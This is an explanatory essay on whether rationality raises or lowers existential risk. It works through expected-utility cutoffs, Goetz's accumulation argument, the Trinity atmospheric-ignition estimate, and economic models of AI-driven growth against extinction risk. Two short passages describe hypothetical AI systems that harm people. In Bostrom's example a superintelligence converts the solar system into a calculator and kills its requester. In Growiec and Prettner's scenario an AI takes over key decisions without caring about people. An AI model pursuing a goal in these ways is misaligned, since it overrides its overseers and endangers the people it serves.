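# Whether greater rationality raises or lowers existential risk

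## What is meant by rationality, risk and utility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His examples include nuclear war and engineered viruses. Writers on the subject disagree about whether greater rationality would raise or lower such risks.

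The more familiar view is that greater rationality would lower existential risk. Bostrom points out that humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Human fears also developed in response to dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics, so they are probably a poor guide to risks on this scale. If bad judgement is the problem, greater rationality should help. Phil Goetz, however, argued in 2009 that rational agents will take a small chance of destroying everything whenever the prize is worth it to them, and that taking enough such chances ends in extinction. On this view, the danger comes from people who reason correctly about what they want. "Rational" means different things in the two arguments, so a reader can accept much of both.

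Most formal models in this field cover only extinction, which keeps the mathematics simple. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists some of the catastrophes they leave out, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a world dictatorship that never falls. She also observes that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature. An argument that extinction is eventually certain therefore needs to include a timescale.

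### Kinds of rationality

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality means making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that lead to the outcomes one prefers. A gambler who knows the exact odds at roulette and wants above all to keep his home, but bets the rent anyway, has only the epistemic kind. A general who makes the best possible plan from a false map is in the opposite position.

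Instrumental rationality sets no limit on what the ends may be. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes it as taking necessary and effective means to our ends, but notes that we ought not to take wicked means, however well they serve those ends. Some philosophers think practical rationality is only instrumental. The published version of Way's entry, *Rationality, instrumental* (2012), adds that if they are right, it may not always be rational to be moral. Decision theorists also usually work with a minimal notion of rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as concerning only how an agent's attitudes fit together, not which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. A person with terrible aims and unreasonable probability estimates can be rational in this sense if their preferences are consistent.

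Rational agents need not be selfish. The blog post *confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012) traces part of the impression that they are to economists, who often call an act irrational when it goes against the actor's own interest, because their simplified models leave out altruism. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a person's values include everything the person cares about, including other people. These values greatly affect how bad an agent considers extinction. A wholly selfish agent counts it as one death, an altruist counts billions, and some altruists add everyone who would have been born later. Equally rational agents can therefore disagree about the same gamble.

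Intelligence, as distinct from rationality, widens the range of things an agent can do. Greaves gives it as the reason only humans have developed technologies that allow massive rises in population and living standards. Some technologies of that kind could also destroy us. More intelligence does not by itself correct a bad goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people have told to solve a mathematical problem. Without any error in its choice of means, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

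### Expected utility and the vNM scale

Expected utility theory is the standard account of instrumental rationality under uncertainty. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, break it into three steps. The agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an action, gives each outcome a number (its utility) for how strongly the agent prefers it, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

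EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

One example is a donor's choice between two charities. The first will certainly save one life. The second has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. If utility is the number of lives saved, the second charity has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 1 for the first. A donor who maximises expected utility will therefore choose the second, despite the 99% chance of saving nobody. Rationality in this sense does not imply caution, which has to come from the agent's utilities and probabilities.

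The usual way to derive utilities from choices between gambles goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If this person finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

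Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility represents an agent's preferences between gambles. It does not measure pleasure, and its zero point is arbitrary. It exists for any agent whose preferences obey four axioms, three of which are completeness, transitivity and independence. Under completeness, the agent can compare any two options. Under transitivity, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under independence, a component shared by two gambles does not affect which one the agent prefers.

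The remaining axiom, continuity, bears on extinction. It implies that if outcome A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is extinction and B is the present situation, an agent who obeys the axioms will accept some chance of extinction, perhaps a tiny one, for any improvement, however slight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) mentions the common feeling that no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. It replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This is a good reply for individual deaths, but it is less clear that the way people treat everyday risks settles anything about human extinction. Refusing to accept any risk of extinction also causes problems. The entry explains that continuity fails when an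 outcome has infinite disvalue. An agent who saw extinction that way would have to give up any finite good to make it even slightly less likely.

### The risk cutoff

How large a chance of extinction is acceptable for a given gain? Let U0 be the agent's expected utility without the gamble and U1 the higher utility that follows if the gamble succeeds. Let p be the probability that it ends in extinction instead, and count extinction as zero. The expected utility of gambling is then

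(1 − p) × U1 + p × 0 = (1 − p) × U1

and the gamble is worth taking when this exceeds U0. Rearranging gives

p < 1 − U0/U1

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the probability of extinction at which the agent is indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. At any lower probability, the agent prefers the gamble. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses this formula to ask when a society should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone.

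If a gamble would raise utility by 1%, from U0 = 100 to U1 = 101, the cutoff is 1 − 100/101, or about 0.99%. It is below 1% because the agent risks losing the improvement as well as what it already has. Doubling utility would justify any risk below 50%, and multiplying it by ten would justify any risk below 90%.

Refusing the gamble, which has utility U0, need not be safe. Suppose that refusing also carries a 2% chance of extinction, perhaps because an enemy is about to get a dangerous weapon. Then U0 drops from 100 to 98, and the cutoff for the same prize of 101 rises to almost 3%. Part of that 3% replaces the extinction risk of refusing.

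The figure of zero for extinction needs some care. Jones calls it a "free normalization", and as a choice of scale it is free, for the same reason that one may call the freezing point of water 0 or 32. What is not free is the claim that some improvement amounts to 1%, because a percentage only makes sense once the zero is in place. If extinction has utility UE, the general formula is

p < (U1 − U0) / (U1 − UE)

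The cutoff is the size of the gain divided by the distance from extinction to the improved outcome. If the present is worth 100, the improved outcome 101 and extinction 0, the cutoff is 0.99%. If the agent also cares about the loss of future generations, and extinction is therefore worth −900, the cutoff falls to 0.1%. Anyone who assigns zero to extinction on a scale that already has another meaning, such as one person's lifetime wellbeing, makes a substantial assumption about how bad extinction is.

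The literature handles this in a few ways. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which models whether to pause research, sets the value of everything after a civilisation-killing event to zero, though it notes that the value need only be very small relative to the alternatives. That is enough for the arithmetic, but it excludes by assumption the agent who values extinction at −900. Greaves avoids the difficulty by defining the value of humanity's future as a difference, the value that immediate, painless extinction would take away. The philosopher Paul Bartha's "relative utility", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works similarly. It compares two outcomes by their distances from a third that is worse than both. If extinction is the third outcome, the general formula above follows directly.

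### Whose probability, and over how long

The p in these formulas is the agent's own estimate. Bostrom also defines risk subjectively. His example is the first atomic bomb test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but given what people knew then, Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

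Instrumental and epistemic rationality can affect existential risk differently. Suppose an agent rejects any project that it believes has more than a 0.99% chance of causing extinction. It believes that a project carries a 0.5% chance, while the evidence supports 3%. Better instrumental rationality would only make the agent more reliable at acting on its mistake, whereas better epistemic rationality would lead it to stop the project. If the agent instead believes the chance is 3% and the evidence supports 0.5%, correcting the belief would lead it to go ahead, creating a risk that nobody would otherwise have run.

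A cutoff applies to a single gamble. For danger that continues over time, the models use a hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction per unit of time given survival so far. With a constant hazard rate δ, the chance of surviving for T years is e^(−δT). At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and the expected time until extinction is a thousand years. The chance of surviving forever is zero at any constant rate above zero, but it can be higher if the rate falls. If the rate started at 0.1% a year and shrank steadily by half every century, the chance of never going extinct from this cause would be about 87%.

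### Two senses of risk aversion

"Risk-averse" has two meanings, and the reply that sensible people are risk-averse and would turn such gambles down works differently for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum for a chance of more.

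A person with a curved utility function gains less utility from each extra unit of a good than from the one before. In growth models like Jones's, the parameter gamma measures this curvature. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and utility stays below a ceiling however rich people become.

Expected utility theory allows a great deal of this kind of caution. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that if utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, the utility curve can be as steep or as flat as one likes. A donor for whom saving 1,000 lives had only 50 times the utility of saving one would choose to save one life for certain over a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and would still be maximising expected utility.

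The risk cutoff already accounts for curvature, however. The 1% gain in the worked case is a gain in utility, measured after diminishing returns, so subtracting them again would count them twice. A 1% rise in income is different. A worker who would accept a 10% pay rise only if the added chance of death stayed below one in a thousand values that rise at about 0.1% of the difference in utility between death and their current life. People who recoil from a 0.9% chance of extinction in return for "1% more utility" may well be picturing something like the pay rise.

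The second coffee drinker's utility is a straight line, and this person is cautious because they give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows a rational agent to do that, but standard expected utility theory does not. An agent of this type can therefore turn down a gamble that is acceptable under the cutoff formula.

### One agent, many agents, everyone affected

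Agents who each accept only a small risk can together create a risk that all of them would refuse. For example, ten countries might each have a project that would raise that country's own utility by 1% but carries an independent 0.5% chance of killing everyone on Earth. Each project's risk is below the cutoff of 0.99%, so every country goes ahead. The combined chance of extinction is then about 4.9%, which all ten countries would have refused if they had been offered the projects as a package, with the same 1% gain for each. Bostrom makes the general point in economic terms, describing the reduction of existential risk as a global public good that markets may undersupply.

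Neither the cutoff nor the behaviour of the ten countries settles whether a gamble is good for everyone it affects. Answering that question requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which vNM utilities do not allow without extra assumptions. Two people can rank the three holidays, and every lottery between them, identically, even if one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Answering the question also requires deciding whether people who do not yet exist count. Bostrom notes that counting them multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a factor that depends on how much one discounts the future.

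## The argument that rational agents will in time destroy all life

Goetz begins his 2009 essay with Bostrom's example of Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, which American scientists carried out in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Goetz quotes Ed Regis, who wrote in a 1992 book that the bomb makers put the odds of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million and went ahead with the test.

Goetz thinks the scientists were right to test the bomb, given what they wanted. A scientist would lose perhaps 30 years of life whether killed by a burning atmosphere or by the enemy. Anyone who sees these deaths as equally bad should favour the test if the bomb lowers the chance of dying in the war by more than three in a million. Because such risks add up, Goetz concludes that becoming more rational "only makes our doom more certain", even though he does not think it rational to choose extinction.

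### Where "three in a million" comes from

The worry dates from the summer of 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss whether an atomic bomb could set off a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller pointed out that nitrogen nuclei in the air can also fuse and release energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe had calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". His calculations soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but Compton never saw them.

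The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reprints the passage. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, and the article does not give the estimate itself. Later retellings have changed both the number and its meaning. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and a historian in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* as 3 in 10 million.

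It is not certain that Compton said it. Philip Ball, in the science magazine Nautilus, notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

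The physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The surviving report, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test, although Konopinski and Teller had worked on the problem during the war. Wherever they lacked data, the three physicists chose the assumption that made the reaction more likely to spread, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Yiu reports that even at 11 billion degrees, the reactions would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost, while real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees. The margin narrowed at still higher temperatures, but reaching those would have taken far larger bombs than any then planned.

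The report does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Kent finds no basis in it for calculating one. It does mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work. Bethe, however, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories that later measurements and calculations had improved the assurance against ignition from one in a million to "one in many trillions".

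Even if ignition was impossible, the scientists could have been wrong to be so sure of it in 1945. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review and that the scientists had reasons to want a reassuring answer. He compares their calculation with the one for the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

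Most errors in the calculation would not have meant that the air could burn, so a 1% chance of error implies a smaller chance of catastrophe. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the calculation was badly wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if it was. The overall risk would then have been one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit of three in a million. Nobody knows the right numbers. Goetz's argument uses Compton's limit as an illustration and would work with a different figure.

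### The premises

Goetz's argument needs four premises:

1. Rational agents accept a small chance of destroying all life if the gain to them is large enough.
2. Extinction is a limited loss to the people making the decision, who care mainly about their own lives.
3. New occasions for such gambles keep arising.
4. The risks do not shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite.

Goetz slightly overstates how much risk a rational agent accepts. He writes that a 1% gain in utility exactly balances a 1% chance of destroying the universe, and that an agent who maximises expected utility cannot refuse a risk of 0.999%. The cutoff worked out earlier was 0.99%, so the agent would refuse both gambles, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. Goetz allows an exception if the agent gives extinction negative utility, but that only lowers the cutoff, as in the earlier example of −900.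 An agent would turn down a three-in-a-million risk only if it considered extinction more than 333,000 times as bad as the gain is good.

Compton seems to have regarded extinction as worse than his own death. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Yet by her account he was willing to accept a small enough risk, as an expected-utility maximiser would be. Caring about everyone then alive might not have changed his decision. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Counting future generations could change the answer, but Goetz doubts that people count them, and cites the US national debt as evidence.

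People also take such gambles in peacetime. Goetz thinks people risk the collapse of much of civilisation through climate change in return for a better standard of living. He also guesses that there is nearly a 1 in 10 chance that some physicist will discover how to destroy the Earth within a century, yet nobody proposes to stop physics. Another of his examples is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which a safety review gave no more than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of destroying the Earth. Goetz's own estimate is about one in a million, mainly because the reviewers might have made a mistake. He still considers it rational to run the machine, because it will probably improve people's lives by more than one part in a million.

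Some existing rules on public safety are much stricter than this. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, an experiment should have no more than about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, even if future generations are given no weight. A society that applied such rules to everything it did would take far smaller risks than those in Goetz's examples, though Goetz could reply that the rules are stricter than a rational agent would choose.

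### How the risks add up

Goetz supposes that once a century, someone in a conflict uses a technique that has a three-in-a-million chance of eliminating life. If p is the chance per century, the probability that the end comes in century n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of centuries until then is

Σ n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/p ≈ 333,333

or about 33.3 million years. Goetz gives 33.8 million, which is a slip in the arithmetic. The expected time is an average over very different outcomes. Life would have an even chance of lasting 23 million years, a 5% chance of lasting 100 million, and about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of lasting a billion.

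This calculation assumes that each century's gamble is independent of the others. Repeated Trinity tests would not have been independent, because whether a given bomb can ignite the air depends on fixed laws of nature. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it can should put the total risk from 1,000 identical tests at about one in a thousand, nearly all of it in the first test. A thousand independent risks of that size would give a 63% chance of disaster. Goetz's argument therefore requires that new dangers keep arising, or that the outcome depends on chance each time.

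Physicists have misjudged how the second kind builds up. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the machine's ten-year life, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out that this does not follow. Five hundred million years contain 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the maximum risk, the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63%. The 2 × 10⁻⁸ figure was only an upper limit, so the real risk could have been far smaller or zero.

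### Accelerating change

Goetz shortens the 33 million years by assuming that history speeds up. If important events become twice as frequent every century, people take one gamble in the first century, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. After n centuries they have taken 2ⁿ − 1 gambles, and the total passes 333,333 between 1,800 and 1,900 years from now. Goetz's figure of about 2,000 years is therefore a fair approximation, although averaging over all the possible dates of extinction gives roughly 1,750. He also tries the inventor Ray Kurzweil's doubling time of two years, though he does not recommend it. This leaves about 40 years by his estimate, or 45 by a more exact one.

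The result depends much more on the doubling than on the danger of each gamble. If gambles came at a constant rate, making each one a thousand times safer would make life last a thousand times longer. If their rate doubles every century, the same change would add only about 1,000 years.

The assumption also implies, strangely, that eighteen centuries from now people would be taking about seven gambles a day, each with a new three-in-a-million chance of destroying all life. One commenter on the essay compared this to expecting rats to multiply forever on a pile of grain. Goetz needs the growth to last for only about 18 doublings, but if it stopped after ten, the expected survival time would be about 33,500 years instead of 1,750. He says that the population cannot keep growing exponentially, because of the speed of light and other physical limits, though he does not explain why the number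 of dangerous events could.

Faster change should also bring defences sooner. Goetz describes the speed-up as a compression of "subjective time", with more happening in each calendar year. If so, people would still get 33 million years' worth of history, in fewer calendar years.

### When survival remains possible

Let pₙ be the chance of extinction in century n, given survival until then. The chance of surviving forever is

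(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as no single century brings certain extinction, this product is greater than zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, and zero if the sum is infinite. The following table applies this rule to risks that all start at three in a million per century.

| How the risk changes | Sum over all time | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Infinite | 0 |
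| Falls in proportion to 1/n | Infinite | 0 |
| Halves every million years | 0.043 | About 96% |
| Falls in proportion to 1/n² | 0.000005 | About 99.9995% |

Even if the risk halves only once every million years, life will probably never end from this cause. If the risk in the nth century is instead proportional to 1/n, extinction is mathematically certain, but the number of centuries before its probability reaches 50% has about 100,000 digits.

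So Goetz's argument works only if the risk stays high, or at least falls too slowly, and it is not enough that the risk never reaches zero. He expects the risk to rise in proportion to population multiplied by technology, but he does not derive this. Economists have since modelled whether the risk falls as a society grows richer.

The arithmetic applies equally to irrational people. A society that unintentionally runs a three-in-a-million risk every century will last as long, on average, as one that accepts the same risk after careful calculation. Rationality would make things worse only if less rational people ran smaller risks, perhaps because of a taboo against gambling with the world. Such a taboo could also increase the danger, since, as one commenter objected, refusing to trade off existential risks does not remove them.

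### Goetz's ways out

Goetz lists five ways in which rationality might not lead to extinction:

1. Life spreads to other planets, stars and galaxies faster than destruction does.
2. Technology stops developing, in a state where defences work perfectly.
3. People stop having conflicts.
4. Rational agents live long enough to protect the future for their own sake.
5. Utility functions change, so that no gain is worth even a tiny chance of destroying life.

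He rejects the first four. He thinks there may be a way to make the change in utility functions work, but says he has not found one. He also considers putting a single benevolent power in charge of the world, but would almost rather let everyone enjoy themselves for 34 million years and then die.

### Spreading through space

Settling other planets protects against disasters that stay on one planet. Suppose each settlement has an independent 1% chance of destruction each century, and survivors always rebuild lost settlements. With ten settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If humanity starts with one settlement and adds another every century, the extinction risks over all time sum to about 1%, so the chance of surviving forever is about 99%, even though each settlement remains as dangerous as before.

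Goetz objects that disasters are not independent. A disease could travel between planets, and an attack on one planet could lead to retaliation against another. If any settlement can start a disaster that destroys all of them, every new settlement adds to the danger. With 100 billion inhabited star systems, even a one-in-a-trillion chance per system per century of starting such a disaster would add up to a risk of nearly 10% a century, and life would last about 1,000 years on average. Goetz suggests that ten million people who never left Earth might be safer from man-made disasters.

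It is unclear whether anything could destroy a whole galaxy. Goetz imagined releasing the energy of the black hole at its centre in an explosion that spreads at nearly the speed of light. Commenters replied that no known physics would allow this, and that stars are enormously far apart. Goetz admitted that he was not a physicist and that the example was "handwavy", but added that when all humans lived on one island, they did not imagine they could one day destroy the Earth.

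Vacuum decay is a more serious candidate. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might tip it into a more stable one, destroying all existing forms of matter as the change spread outwards. Kent describes work by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who found that present or foreseeable particle colliders are considerably less likely to trigger this than natural events in the past were. But a civilisation millions of years from now might have more powerful machines.

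Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant enough galaxies will eventually be out of reach of anything that travels at the speed of light. People who had already settled in them would then be safe from a disaster that began here. Goetz's main objection to the space reply is that events can speed up exponentially while light speed limits how fast anyone can escape. That objection matters only for disasters that can follow people from star to star.

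### Defences that outpace weapons

Goetz expects weapons to keep appearing before the defences against them. He thinks, for example, that people's ability to wipe out life with biological weapons will for a time exceed their ability to stop such weapons. His standard for safety is a risk below one in a million per century, and he says he knows of no defence with such a low failure rate.

A commenter pointed out that the defence does not need to be perfect. If attacks capable of killing everyone would have a three in a million chance of succeeding each century without a defence, a defence that fails one time in three lowers the risk to one in a million. A defence that fails one time in a million lowers it to three in a trillion, which gives an expected survival time of 33 trillion years. Any constant risk eventually leads to extinction, so defences would have to keep improving. But if they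 reduced the remaining risk by just 1% each century, starting from three in a million, the chance of surviving forever would be about 99.97%.

The period before a defence exists is harder to deal with. Every new technology that could end the world may bring another such period, and the risks add up. Their total could still be finite if later periods were safer, or if only a limited number of these technologies could be discovered. One commenter expected destructive technology to stabilise, and another suggested that the laws of physics might set a limit.

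If there is even a modest chance of such a limit, extinction is not inevitable. The universe either has the limit or does not, and this does not change from century to century. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the limit exists, and that humanity would then have a 50% chance of surviving all the dangers. The chance of surviving forever would be at least 10%.

In the discussion that followed the essay, Goetz weakened his claim. He wrote that he was "not pretending this is an airtight case" and hoped it would lead readers to question at least one of three assumptions: that existential threats disappear as rationality increases, that rationality is always the best policy, and that being rational means maximising expected utility.

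## How much extinction risk a rational planner accepts for economic growth

Goetz's argument depends on how much risk rational agents accept, and on whether they keep accepting it as they grow richer. Economists study both questions with an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner, who chooses for everyone and maximises expected utility. The planner has no rivals and makes no mistakes, so the planner has knowingly accepted any risk that remains. Jones gives this planner a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. His example is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the mathematics would be the same for any other such technology.

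### When to stop

The planner decides for how many years, T, to run the technology. In each of those years consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a hazard rate δ of extinction. If consumption starts at c₀, it ends at c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. Expected utility is then proportional to

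e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the technology for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The extra year also brings a probability δ of losing everything, at a cost of δ × u(c). The planner should continue until the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is usually above 1 because the first units of consumption, which keep a person alive, matter far more than the last ones. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the loss from extinction and the gain from growth equally.

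Jones estimates v(c) for the United States from what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is typical for a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years, so each year of life is worth about $250,000. Dividing this by annual consumption per person, about $40,000, gives a v(c) of about 6.

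The planner should therefore start only if g/δ is above 6. For a technology that brings 10% growth, the hazard rate must be below about 1.7% a year.

### How much risk the planner takes

Jones considers 10% growth and a hazard rate of 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. Both figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Curvature (gamma) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
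| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In each case the planner waits for the value of a year of life to rise from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, this value rises by only 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. When gamma is 2, the value rises almost in proportion to consumption, so a 57% increase is enough.

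If the hazard rate δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so all three planners stop immediately. This change in δ, which is well within the range of expert disagreement, moves the logarithmic planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

A lower hazard rate can also lead the logarithmic planner to accept more total risk. At 0.1% a year, the planner would run the technology for 940 years, accepting a 61% chance of extinction. As the hazard rate approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. When gamma is 2, the planner accepts a total risk of at most about 5%, whatever the hazard rate.

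All these planners eventually stop gambling. Each year of success makes life more valuable and further consumption less so, until the next gamble is no longer worth taking. Goetz did not allow for this effect, but it requires gamma to be at least 1. If gamma is 0.5, the value of a year of life falls as people get richer, and a planner offered 10% growth at a 1% hazard rate never stops. The chance of survival shrinks towards zero while expected utility grows without limit.

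The rule also implies that rich and poor people will disagree about how much risk to accept. When gamma is 2, v(c) is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the US average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would accept a hazard rate of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth, and the richer person would accept less than 0.8%.

This model makes the planner too willing to gamble because it assumes that growth ends when the technology is switched off, whereas a real economy would probably keep growing. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth of 2% a year after the switch-off. When utility is nearly logarithmic, the planner then runs the technology for 15 years instead of 37, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

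The post also considers a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the hazard rate from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of its cases the pause makes the planner worse off, because it delays benefits that the planner discounts. The pause helps only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction.

### Infinite consumption

In a second model, Jones gives the planner a single choice between ordinary growth of 2% a year and a technology with a one-time chance of killing everyone. Discounting and ordinary mortality together reduce the weight of later benefits by 2% a year. The highest risks the planner would accept are as follows.

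| Curvature (gamma) | Technology brings 10% growth | Technology brings infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A planner would refuse a 10% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption because utility has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. When gamma is 2 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. People today have a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would only raise it to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth also raises utility toward 7, with a discounted average of 6.5, so the planner accepts a risk of at most 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

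Even with a ceiling, the planner may accept a large risk. When gamma is 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and people today are at 6, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 93.4%. When gamma is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and points out that economists mostly use values above 1. The planner also accepts much more risk if the technology lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

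### Dangers that arrive later

The danger in this second model strikes immediately or never. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also covers dangers that arrive later. It describes an AI that does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the most important decisions. The AI might not care about people at all. Its goal might leave out something they need, such as fresh water, or include something deadly to them. Rapid growth might have side effects that slowly build up, or the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

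The paper's main case uses a gamma of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and annual growth of 30% with the AI and 1.75% without it. The table shows the most risk the planner would accept in this case and, for comparison, under logarithmic utility.

| Danger | Gamma = 1.5 | Gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 45% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | After 196 years | After 42 years |
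| Chance of extinction after 50 years, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction | 1.2% | Any |
| Hazard rate that rises towards a maximum | Maximum of 0.009% a year | Maximum of 1.7% a year |

They also try a hazard rate that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. When gamma is 1.5, the planner rejects the AI unless this effect is too small for their numerical method to distinguish from zero.

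The planner with a gamma of 1.5 is much stricter than any in Jones's tables, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and do not adjust it to match what people will pay for safety. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. When gamma is 1.5, people who consume that much already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption instead of 6. The timing of the danger matters less, because the cutoff is tiny even for immediate extinction.

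Keeping the same growth and discount rates but setting the value of a year of life at 6 raises the cutoff for immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. A planner may have good reasons to regard extinction as far worse than people's choices about their own safety suggest, but those reasons need an argument from outside the model.

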